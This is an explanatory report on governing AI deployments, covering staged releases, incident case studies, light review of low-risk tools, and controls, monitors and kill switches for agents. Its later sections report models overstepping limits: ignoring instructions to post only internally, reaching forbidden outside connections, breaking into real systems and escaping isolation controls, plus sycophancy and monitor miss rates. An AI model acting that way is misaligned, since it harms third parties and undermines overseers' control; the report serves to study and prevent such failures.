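Regression testing means rerunning old tests to check that what used to work still does. In a canary release, a small share of users or cases gets the update first, and the share grows only if no problem appears.

If a team rewords one line of a prompt in an R1 service, a colleague must read the change and someone must log it. At R3, the same edit goes to a change board and then to a canary release. If a team retrains the model in an R4 service, people outside the team must validate the model again. CDDO bans silent updates at every level, and each model change must be recorded in the model registry and the decision log.

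The R4 entry for a new version is unclear. Read literally, it could let a critical service switch versions without a canary, as long as the service passes its quarterly review. But CDDO's general rules for R4 call for a "rigorous canary with kill-switch", so the sensible reading is that a critical service needs both the canary and the review.

The thresholds in this reference document are defaults. Departments may set stricter accuracy minimums but need the AI governance board's approval to relax them. CDDO expects every department to use the same update table, but gives no evidence for choosing 5% and 25% and does not say how long each stage should last.

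### When a supplier changes the model

If a supplier changes a model, CDDO applies a presumption to pause, which means the service stops until the department has revalidated it. This hard rule covers all four levels, although the table's R1 entry only requires the team to tell the owner. Telling the owner is probably enough for a tool that searches a staff handbook.

Pausing is harder for a service that people depend on. If the triage tool stops, caseworkers need another way to order the claims, such as by date, and enough staff to do it. At 150 reviews a day, the pause would last two days if the agency had to check 299 new cases, and 20 days if it had to check 2,995. If the supplier changed the model every month, a service that needed 2,995 checks would be out of use about two-thirds of the time. To shorten the pause, the agency could keep a set of past claims with known correct answers,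 run them automatically through the updated model in an afternoon, and refresh the set as the benefit rules change.

The presumption also depends on the department learning of the change, and few suppliers make that easy. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available while the department tests the new one. Without the second requirement, the supplier may withdraw the old version and leave the department unable to roll back.

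### What a 5% canary can show

For the triage tool, a 5% canary covers 500 of the 10,000 daily cases. By the zero-failure bound, 2,995 cases without a harmful error support a limit of 1 harmful error in 1,000, so the first stage takes six days. If the new version makes 5 harmful errors in 1,000 instead of the old version's 1, the canary produces 12 extra errors in those six days, compared with 240 under an immediate full release.

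The six-day figure depends on someone checking every case in the canary. With only 150 reviews a day, the agency would again need 20 days.

A requirement for 2,995 clean cases is also the wrong test for errors that already occur at the limit. A new version as good as the old one, with 1 harmful error in 1,000 cases, would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a version with a tenth of that error rate would fail about a quarter of the time. The requirement suits failures that should be much rarer than the limit. For more common failures, the agency should test whether the new version does worse than the old one.

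Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends running the old and new versions at the same time and measuring them separately. In its example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. Someone watching only the total might mistake that for ordinary variation. Comparing results from different times is also risky, because people may use the service differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

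The two groups can still interfere with each other. All claims in the triage tool share one queue, so if the new version wrongly marks its 5% as urgent, it pushes the other 95% down. The old version would then seem to be causing delays. The agency could avoid this by having caseworkers open each group's claims in proportion to its size.

Choosing who goes first is also an ethical decision. A random 5% of claimants will include some people at risk of eviction. Leaving them out protects them at first, but then the canary provides no evidence about the claimants with the most to lose. The agency could exclude them from the 5% stage and have a caseworker read all of their claims in the next stage.

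### Slow harm and unnoticed errors

A canary can't detect harm that appears after it ends. Suppose the agency again learns of errors only from appeals that take 30 days. It runs the 5% stage for six days and the 25% stage for two, sees no problem and releases the new version to everyone. By the time the first appeal succeeds, the new version has made 912 extra harmful errors, compared with 1,200 without a canary. Keeping the share at 5% for the full 30 days would limit the extra errors to 60, but the agency could then release only about one update a month.

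A canary release fails, however long it runs, if nobody recognises the errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The company normally tests changes on small canary groups, but its checks missed the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic greatly increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

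In 2026, three changes reduced the quality of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and two related products but did not affect the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A customer who tested only the model through the API would have missed the problem, which is a reason to test the whole configured system.

Canary releases are still useful for faults that show up quickly. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This is a company's estimate for a traffic app, where crashes and failed requests are easy to count.

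### Error budgets

An error budget is how much a service may fail before its team must stop releasing new features. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures for a service that receives a million requests in four weeks. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that exceeds its budget halts all changes, except security fixes and fixes for top-priority problems, until the service is back within its target. The policy also requires a written investigation of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

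The agency could apply this to harmful errors. A target of 99.8% would allow 560 errors in four weeks, and the agency normally makes 280. If a bad update raised daily errors from 10 to 50, the agency would reach its limit in a week. But if the same update were only in a 5% canary, the four-week total would never rise above 336, which is too few to halt the update, so the canary needs its own limit.

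Stopping new releases also leaves the faulty one in place. Google Cloud describes a scenario in which errors rise slowly and the engineers try to fix the cause instead of reversing the change. Their fixes go live on day 16 and don't work. By then, rolling back two weeks of daily releases is impractical, and the service exceeds its error budget on day 20.

If developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases almost always follows. An error budget counts every error equally, which is reasonable for failed searches but not for evictions. The team running an R3 or R4 service should therefore investigate each severe error, however much of the error budget remains.

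### CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of new rules for recognising attacks. The file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

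One of the new rules required the program to read a 21st field, but Falcon supplied only 20. The program read past the end of its data and crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch had existed since February. Until July, every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. The software that checked new rules was written for 21 fields too, and it passed the file.

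CrowdStrike already released Falcon's program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that rule files skipped those stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. It relied instead on the automatic check, on a stress test from March, and on the fact that four earlier files of the same type had worked. But none of those files had used the 21st field, so they were poor evidence for a file that did.

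CrowdStrike didn't release the file to a small group of computers first. Even a small canary release would probably have revealed the fault, because a crash is so easy to detect. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs, stopped the program from reading past the end of its data, and began testing every new rule and every field. Rule files now go to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

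### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model that flattered them, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had released the update to a few users first, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

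OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this. It decided to launch and later called this the wrong decision.

The retest and the approval both failed. The canary measured whether users liked the answers, which is a poor test for flattery because people often enjoy it. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

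The reversal went better. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests, blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the user numbers look good, and announcing subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance, so an organisation with a rule to pause when its supplier changes a model would have had no warning.

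### Cloudflare's outage, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to tell people from bots. Every five minutes, its software generated a file listing the features for the model to use and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the file to contain duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that read the file could handle no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed (Cloudflare, 2025).

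Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected the problem three minutes later. Diagnosis took much longer, partly because the company was updating its database gradually, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's separate status page happened to go down too, and engineers suspected an attack. They didn't concentrate on restoring an old copy of the file until 13:37, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The gradual database update had caused changes in another component that were not staged.

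Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare released program code in stages but not configuration. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised to release configuration in stages too. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically. A program that can't read a new file keeps using the old one or, if there is none, lets traffic through without the bot check. The company expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system catches it.

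For some services, Cloudflare sends changes to customers on its free plan first. This protects its most critical customers, but a public authority would find it hard to justify a similar choice about which residents face the risk first.

### Urgent security fixes

The strongest reason to release updates quickly is that attackers may move faster. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, points out that attackers can study a security patch to find the hole it closes, then break into systems that haven't installed it. Customers who stay one or two versions behind to avoid faulty updates therefore risk this kind of attack. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both skipped stages because they were trying to keep up with attackers.

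A short canary can still catch the worst faults. If the agency's cases arrive evenly, about 21 would go through a 5% canary in an hour. If a fix broke 1 case in 5, there would be a 99% chance of seeing the fault in that time. The chance of seeing an error that affects 1 case in 1,000 would be only 2%. For an urgent fix, the agency could accept that uncertainty, release to everyone after the hour and continue testing afterwards. It could also approve certain kinds of fix in advance, as regulators do for some changes to medical devices.

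Rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability, so the agency needs another way to limit the damage if the fix goes wrong, such as switching off the affected feature or the whole tool. CDDO lists a publicly known vulnerability that affects the model as a reason to pause a service. Pausing gives engineers time to test, but it only works if staff can manage without the tool.

Teams working on an urgent fix can also rush changes that aren't urgent. In December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a fix for a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the fix, and Cloudflare decided to switch the tool off. That second change could have waited, but it went to the whole network within seconds and caused an outage that affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25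 minutes.

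## Light review for low-risk tools

Most of the AI in an office doesn't need a canary release or a rehearsed rollback. If a tool that searches the staff handbook gives a wrong answer, staff can check the handbook itself. But the organisation still has to know that the tool exists and notice if people start using it for something riskier.

### The least a review should keep

Suppose a hospital trust in England buys a meeting summariser. Staff will use its notes only to remind themselves what was said, so the trust puts the tool at R1, the lowest of the UK's four levels. A minimum record might look like this.

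| Control | The trust's entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Product, supplier, level and date of approval |
| Owner | The head of office services, with a named deputy |
| Stated use | Reminders of internal meetings; not for official records, patients or staff conduct |
| Privacy | Who can read the notes; recordings deleted after 30 days |
| Security | Staff log-in only; the tool can't send or file anything |
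| Usage log | Number of meetings each month, by department |
| Complaints | An email address at the foot of every note |
| Random checks | Six notes a week, compared with the recording by someone who was there |
| Triggers | Events that make the trust sort the tool again |

The stated use needs the most care, because nobody can spot a changed use without knowing the original one. An entry that said only "productivity" would cover almost anything the trust later did with the tool.

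The UK government's guidance on *AI governance* recommends an inventory of all the AI systems an organisation has deployed, but some are easy to miss. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) points out that office software now includes AI by default, sometimes without users noticing. A feature that arrives in an update has no purchase order, so the trust's IT staff would have to look for new features and add them to the inventory themselves.

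### Existing rules and proposals

CDDO's model requires a basic test, usage logs, and light privacy and security checks at R1. The test is lenient, since a tool can pass with 70% accuracy and unsupported claims on up to 10% of representative prompts. But the model also sets seven commitments for every live service, some of them demanding, including privacy and equality assessments before the first real user, a tested off switch, and live dashboards for accuracy, fairness, unsupported claims and cost. The dashboards for a handbook search tool could easily cost more than the tool itself.

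Pre-approved routes could reduce this work. CDDO lets departments deploy certain common kinds of tool at R1 and R2 with standard controls and no separate board review. A department could then assess privacy once for each kind of tool. Australia's Department of Finance similarly gives standing approval to low-risk uses, according to a page from the ANU School of Cybernetics. One example is drafting emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot with information up to a set security classification. Anyone who wants to go beyond these uses must complete an impact assessment and register the new use. Because the approval specifies the product, the task and the data, staff can tell when they have gone beyond it.

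Under the UK route, however, the department's assurance board must sign off any tool that doesn't fit a pre-approved pattern, even at R1. A harmless but unfamiliar tool would therefore wait for the same board as a benefits triage system.

*How our AI governance framework is enabling responsible use of AI* (2024) describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade approved traditional machine learning quickly, because it had long experience of the risks, and reviewed generative AI more closely. Familiar methods may well need less technical review, but a familiar statistical model can still do serious harm if it is used to decide who gets a loan.

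US bank supervisors let a bank do little more for an immaterial model than identify it and monitor its performance and use. If the bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve guidance recommends considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. The guidance doesn't cover summarisers built on language models.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) is binding on most federal departments and agencies. They must assess every new use of AI against a list of criteria. A use is in scope if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, or is designed to use personal data. Other uses can go ahead under existing privacy and security law. Under the agency's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, a department must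 reassess an out-of-scope use if its scope, usage or operation changes materially. However, the *Standard for accountability* requires a register entry and a named owner only for in-scope uses, so nobody may be responsible for noticing such a change in a low-risk tool.

*From Ethics to Assurance*, an article by the innovation director of NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU, proposes the longest review cycle, with administrative and summarisation tools reviewed every two to three years or when a major version comes out. Elsewhere, it gives the interval for lower-risk systems as two years. If staff began using the same software for a different purpose, that change would not trigger a review.

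| Approach | When someone looks again | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK model, R1 | After a change to the prompt, model or documents | Reference model, not law |
| Immaterial models at US banks | When conditions could make the model material | Guidance that supervisors do not enforce |
| Out-of-scope uses in Australia | After a material change in scope, usage or operation | Mandatory for most federal bodies |
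| NHS support unit's article | Every two to three years, or at a major version | Proposal only |

The UK model's status is less settled than its version number, 1.0, suggests, because CDDO lists it on *AI Technology Enablement*, an alpha page that is "not an official GOV.UK page". The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, is official guidance. It warns that new risks can come from changes in how people use a system, as well as from changes to the model or its data.

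### When to sort a tool again

A trigger is useful only if somebody can see that it has happened. The hospital trust could use these.

| Event | How the trust could find out | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new purpose or department | Usage log; the owner asks departments every three months | Pause the new use |
| Data about patients or staff conduct | Random checks | Pause the new use and restrict access to the notes |
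| Notes enter an official record | A search of the records for the tool's footer | Pause, and check the notes already there |
| A new feature or permission | Supplier's notices; a monthly look at the settings | Leave it switched off |
| A new model | Supplier's notices; a fixed set of test recordings | Repeat the basic test |
| Use doubles | Usage log | Check more notes |
| A serious complaint | The complaints address | Investigate that day |
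| A year without any of these | Calendar | The owner confirms that the entry is still true |

In most cases, the trust can pause the new use and leave the approved one running, so a false alarm costs little.

### The meeting summariser's first year

In January, the trust tests the summariser and finds an unsupported statement in 8% of its notes. That is within the 10% limit for R1, and people who were at the meeting will probably spot the mistakes.

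By March, several departments are circulating the notes as minutes, with lists of who agreed to do what. Because the notes have become an official record, that use belongs at R2, where CDDO's limit for unsupported claims is 5%. The tool fails this stricter limit, so staff must go back to writing their own minutes until the tool improves, though they can still use it for reminders. Before it can produce minutes again, the trust has to test it more widely, screen it for bias, complete a privacy assessment and set up alerts for drift.

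In June, a manager uses the summariser at a meeting about a nurse's timesheets. According to the summary, the nurse admitted falsifying one, but nobody at the meeting said that. The approved use excludes meetings about staff conduct, so the trigger should have fired when the manager first recorded one. The usage log might not have shown this, because it counts meetings by department and the manager's department already used the tool. An on-screen question about the type of meeting before each recording would have given the trust a better chance of detecting the excluded use.

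The trust must stop using the tool in disciplinary cases and correct the nurse's file. It should tell the nurse what happened and check every other disciplinary file for the tool's footer. If the 30 days have passed, the recording is gone and the trust has to rely on what people remember. Deleting recordings early was a sensible privacy rule when the notes were only reminders, but it makes them unsuitable as evidence.

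R3 fits staff disciplinary meetings because an error could lead to someone losing their job, although CDDO gives no example involving staff discipline. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also lists employment decisions among the areas that need particular care. At R3, the limit for unsupported claims falls to 2%. To be 95% confident of meeting it, the trust would need 149 notes in a row without an unsupported claim. It would also need tests on different groups of speakers, a defined way to appeal and the assurance board's approval. For a few disciplinary meetings a year, having a person take the notes would be cheaper.

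In September, a clinic starts pasting consultation summaries into patient records. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor who relies on it could prescribe a dangerous drug. This use belongs at R4, and the trigger should fire at the first consultation, before any summary reaches a record.

The head of office services is no longer the right person to decide. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for a clinical safety officer, a safety case, a hazard log, a data protection assessment and a monitoring plan. Clinicians must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it, and the trust should audit the resulting records. These duties would still apply if the trust called the clinic's use a pilot, because NHS England doesn't let organisations use pilots to bypass compliance. It also limits pilots to four months. The trust also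 has to find the summaries already in patient records and have clinicians check them, starting with those of patients still receiving treatment.

The summariser may still not count as a medical device. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, says in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that software which only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review and edit is not a medical device. It becomes one if the supplier adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, even if the screen carries a disclaimer. It also becomes one if the supplier advertises that the summaries guide diagnosis, even if the software is unchanged. The trust therefore needs to watch the supplier's marketing as well as its updates.

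By December, the trust has to decide whether to treat its summariser as one tool or several. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies assess a general-purpose product as a single use at its highest level of risk, or assess each use separately. The first option would subject every staff meeting to the controls needed for one clinic. Separate assessments suit the trust better, as long as it can block the summariser in the clinic and buy a suitable product for consultations. Otherwise, the separation depends on busy staff remembering which meetings they can use the summariser in.

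### What light review saves

In an invented example, the trust has 100 low-risk tools, a full review takes ten working days and a light one takes half a day. Light review would then save 950 working days, which the reviewers could spend on the sepsis alert. The saving would be large under most plausible assumptions, but it is less certain to prevent more harm, because nobody has tested the allocation rules in Srivastava's framework or shown that reviewers use the spare time well.

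Light review also takes ongoing staff time. Checking six outputs a week from each of 100 tools, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours a week. The trust could keep that rate for its most widely used tools and check the others a few times a year.

The second argument is that slow approval pushes staff towards tools the organisation can't see. Participants in the NIST workshops reported staff using personal accounts alongside approved tools, and NHS England warns that some users may bypass their organisation's policies and approvals. This is evidence that unapproved use happens, but not that faster approval reduces it. Some staff may simply prefer the other product, or may not want their employer to read what they ask. The argument is most convincing where an organisation has no approved tool for a common task.

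The harm from delay is also easy to exaggerate. According to the National Audit Office, saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time. If so, a summariser doesn't justify ten days of review, but the trust also wouldn't lose much by waiting two weeks for a basic check.

### Small errors and unnoticed uses

If the trust summarises 2,000 meetings a week and 1% of the notes misreport a decision, it will have 1,040 wrong notes in a year. Six random checks a week would find about three of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but nearly all the wrong notes would remain uncorrected.

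Errors can also spread to people who are unable to recognise them. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes a hypothetical analyst who copies AI-written research into an urgent briefing after a quick look. Colleagues cite the briefing, and its error spreads through the organisation before anyone notices. The example shows a weakness in relying on users to check outputs, since people often choose these tools because they are short of time.

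The best real-world evidence comes from social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to the charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CARE also mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The Institute called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch" (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*). Social workers saw benefits, including less administrative work, but safeguards were inconsistent and there was no consensus on when to use the tools (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026).

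Notes about vulnerable people in care were never low-risk, so these findings don't show that light review fails for low-risk tools. They show what can happen when an organisation judges a tool by what it is called. The UK government's own summariser, Minute, has gone to ministers' offices and 22 councils, and its page on *Frontline services* promotes it for both meetings and appointments. The same software may produce notes of a planning meeting and of a social worker's visit, but only the planning notes could be suitable for light review.

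Changes in how a tool is used are harder to find than errors because the tool may still be working correctly. The National Audit Office lists pilots that drift into live use without proper controls among the main pitfalls of testing AI. A drop in accuracy might trigger an alert, but when the clinic starts pasting notes into patient records, the usage log shows only a slight rise in use. The trust is most likely to notice the change if the tool's owner visits departments and asks what people do with the notes.

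## Agents that act on other systems

A meeting summariser only writes text, so its mistakes do no harm until a person relies on them. An agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools or acting on other systems, and may have done harm before anyone reads its reply.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's refund agent when her parcel will arrive. The agent opens the account of another customer with the same name, notices that the orders don't match, opens the right account and replies that the parcel is due on Thursday. A reviewer who reads only the reply will pass it because it is correct, but the agent has looked at a stranger's address and purchases. Srivastava notes that an agent can also take only permitted steps and still give a wrong answer. The shop would fix the first fault by tightening permissions and the second by improving the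 delivery data, but it can't tell from the replies alone which fault occurred.

Monitoring should therefore cover the whole sequence of actions, from the customer's request to the last record the agent changed. Checking each action separately can also miss the problem. If the shop lets the agent refund up to £50, three £40 refunds on the same order would each pass, although they total £120.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results on a public website, and the model posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

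OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. The company then replayed a small set of earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. A replay tests a monitor on known failures, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

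When the sequence is the unit, 299 clean conversations of six actions each count as 299 clean cases, not 1,794, because the actions in a conversation depend on each other. Longer tasks are also riskier. If each step independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the agent's authority, a 20-step task would have an 18% chance of including at least one such step.

### Four classes of action

The operator can also use Srivastava's grades of reversibility to set the point at which a person must approve an action. The shop might, for example, use these controls.

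| Class | Example | Logged | Sampled afterwards | Checked before execution | Approved by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside effect | Searching the returns policy | The search and its result | A few conversations a week | The tool is on the permitted list | No |
| Easily undone | Putting an order on hold | Also the previous setting, so that software can restore it | A few conversations a day | The order belongs to this customer | No |
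| Undone only with effort | Paying a refund | Also the result of every check | Twenty conversations a day | Customer, order, amount and running totals | Above £50 an order |
| Irreversible | Deleting a customer's account | Also what the approver saw | Every case | Identity, and a waiting period | Always |

Some actions are hard to classify. Reading an account changes nothing, but it can lead to a disclosure that can't be undone, so the shop should check whose account it is before the agent reads it.

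Every message to a customer is technically irreversible too, but if a person had to approve each one, the shop would have little reason to use an agent. The shop therefore has to weigh severity together with reversibility. Most replies about parcels can go out without approval, as long as the agent can access only the data of the customer it is talking to.

### Permissions outside the model

The model may fail to follow a prompt instruction such as "never refund more than £50", so the limit belongs in a server check like the one in the earlier safety case.

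Spending and rate limits cap the damage from a mistake that nobody foresaw. They should apply per order, per customer and per day as well as per payment, or small refunds will add up. Srivastava would limit how many times work can be passed from one agent to another, and would never give the second agent authority that the first one lacks. The agents also need to share one budget, because ten agents with a daily limit of £5,000 each could spend £50,000 a day.

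Fixed rules work for amounts and account numbers, but not for judging what a user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming agent that uses a second model for this judgement. The agent can read and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project unchecked, because the project's version history can show and reverse the edits. Almost everything else goes to the second model, which decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. It also reviews work when one agent delegates to another and when the results come back.

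Two examples come from Anthropic's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program, and the agent tried to delete the shared copies as well. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Each action served the user's goal, but the user had not authorised it.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An operator should therefore set fixed limits wherever it can and use the checker for actions those limits don't cover.

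Official guidance also calls for limiting agents' risks early. Singapore launched a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to take responsibility. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The regulator updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI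 Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

### A refund agent's day

In this invented example, the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day. It may refund up to £50 an order by itself, and may issue no more than 60 refunds an hour.

| Time | What happens | What the controls do |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | A customer asks about returning a sale item, and the agent searches the policy | The log records the search |
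| 09:30 | The agent requests £30 for a broken kettle | The server checks the login, the order and any earlier refunds, then pays |
| 11:15 | The agent requests £180 for a returned coat | A member of staff looks at the return record and approves |
| 13:40 | The agent tries to open the account of a customer with the same name | The server refuses, and the log records the attempt |
| 14:20 | The agent requests three refunds of £40 on one order | The server pays the first and holds the other two for a person |
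| 16:00 | A price-matching tool breaks, and the agent starts refunding £10 to people who are owed nothing | The hourly limit stops the agent by 16:30 |
| 17:00 | The working day ends | Staff read twenty whole conversations and compare the log with the bank's list of payments |

The fault at 16:00 is the most expensive. Every wrong refund passes the server's checks, because the customer is logged in, the order is real and £10 is well under the limit. At 120 wrong refunds an hour, the agent pays out at most £600 before it reaches the hourly limit. If it had continued at that rate until staff read a report at 09:00 the next day, it would have made 2,040 wrong refunds and lost £20,400.

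The refused attempt at 13:40 did no harm but is still worth counting. Srivastava's fictional refund agent has a daily report comparing attempted refunds with completed ones, and the shop could do the same for account access. If refused attempts rose from two a day to fifty, no customer would have lost any privacy yet, but the server's check would be the only thing protecting them.

### Stopping an agent

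To stop the refund agent, the shop has to withdraw the agent's permission to pay, hold the requests it has already made, stop any agents it has delegated to and pass waiting customers to staff. These steps should work whether or not the model follows an instruction to stop. Closing the chat window is not enough, because it doesn't stop a payment that is already in a queue.

OpenAI has built a central switch for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the switch itself fails. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the switch acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

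The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to intervene. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot over a connection it wasn't supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job didn't stop for another two and a half hours. The refund agent would make about one wrong refund in 35 seconds and 300 in two and a half hours. Preventing most of those refunds would require a quicker decision to intervene.

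An operator can speed up the decision by stopping the agent unless somebody objects. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops a run if staff can't clear it in that time. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. An automatic stop suits a training run or a refund agent, which can wait. For an agent partway through moving a company's records between databases, the operator would first have to work out where it can safely stop.

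### When a sealed test is not sealed

Suppose a team is testing how well a model can break into computers. The team correctly rates the test as high-risk, but it seals off the test environment and lets the model act freely inside because nothing in it belongs to anyone else. Every decision about what to check then depends on the environment staying sealed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems and harmed real organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.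 Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, isolation controls were in place but failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says its models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full abilities. The models got past the controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

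A sealed environment needs testing like any other safeguard. Before each run, software can try to connect to a harmless outside address, and the run shouldn't start if the connection succeeds. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects a connection.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before its release to the public. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The first move may matter most because it can give the model access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. This sharply increases the harm the model could do, even if nobody has changed the model itself.

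These reviews are internal, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations had begun to assess the company's safeguards and monitoring from within. Monitoring may become harder as models improve, since some can already detect when they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note.

### Can people approve every action?

If each of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations involves six actions and a person spends 30 seconds on each action, approving them all takes 50 hours a day. If staff approve only refunds above £50, and there are 24 of those a day, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in two hours.

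Requiring more approvals can also make each one a weaker safeguard. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

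The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. At least for this kind of approval, a tired person adds very little to a good automatic check.

These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting a live database might read more closely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it wrote earlier that the checker can't replace careful human review there.

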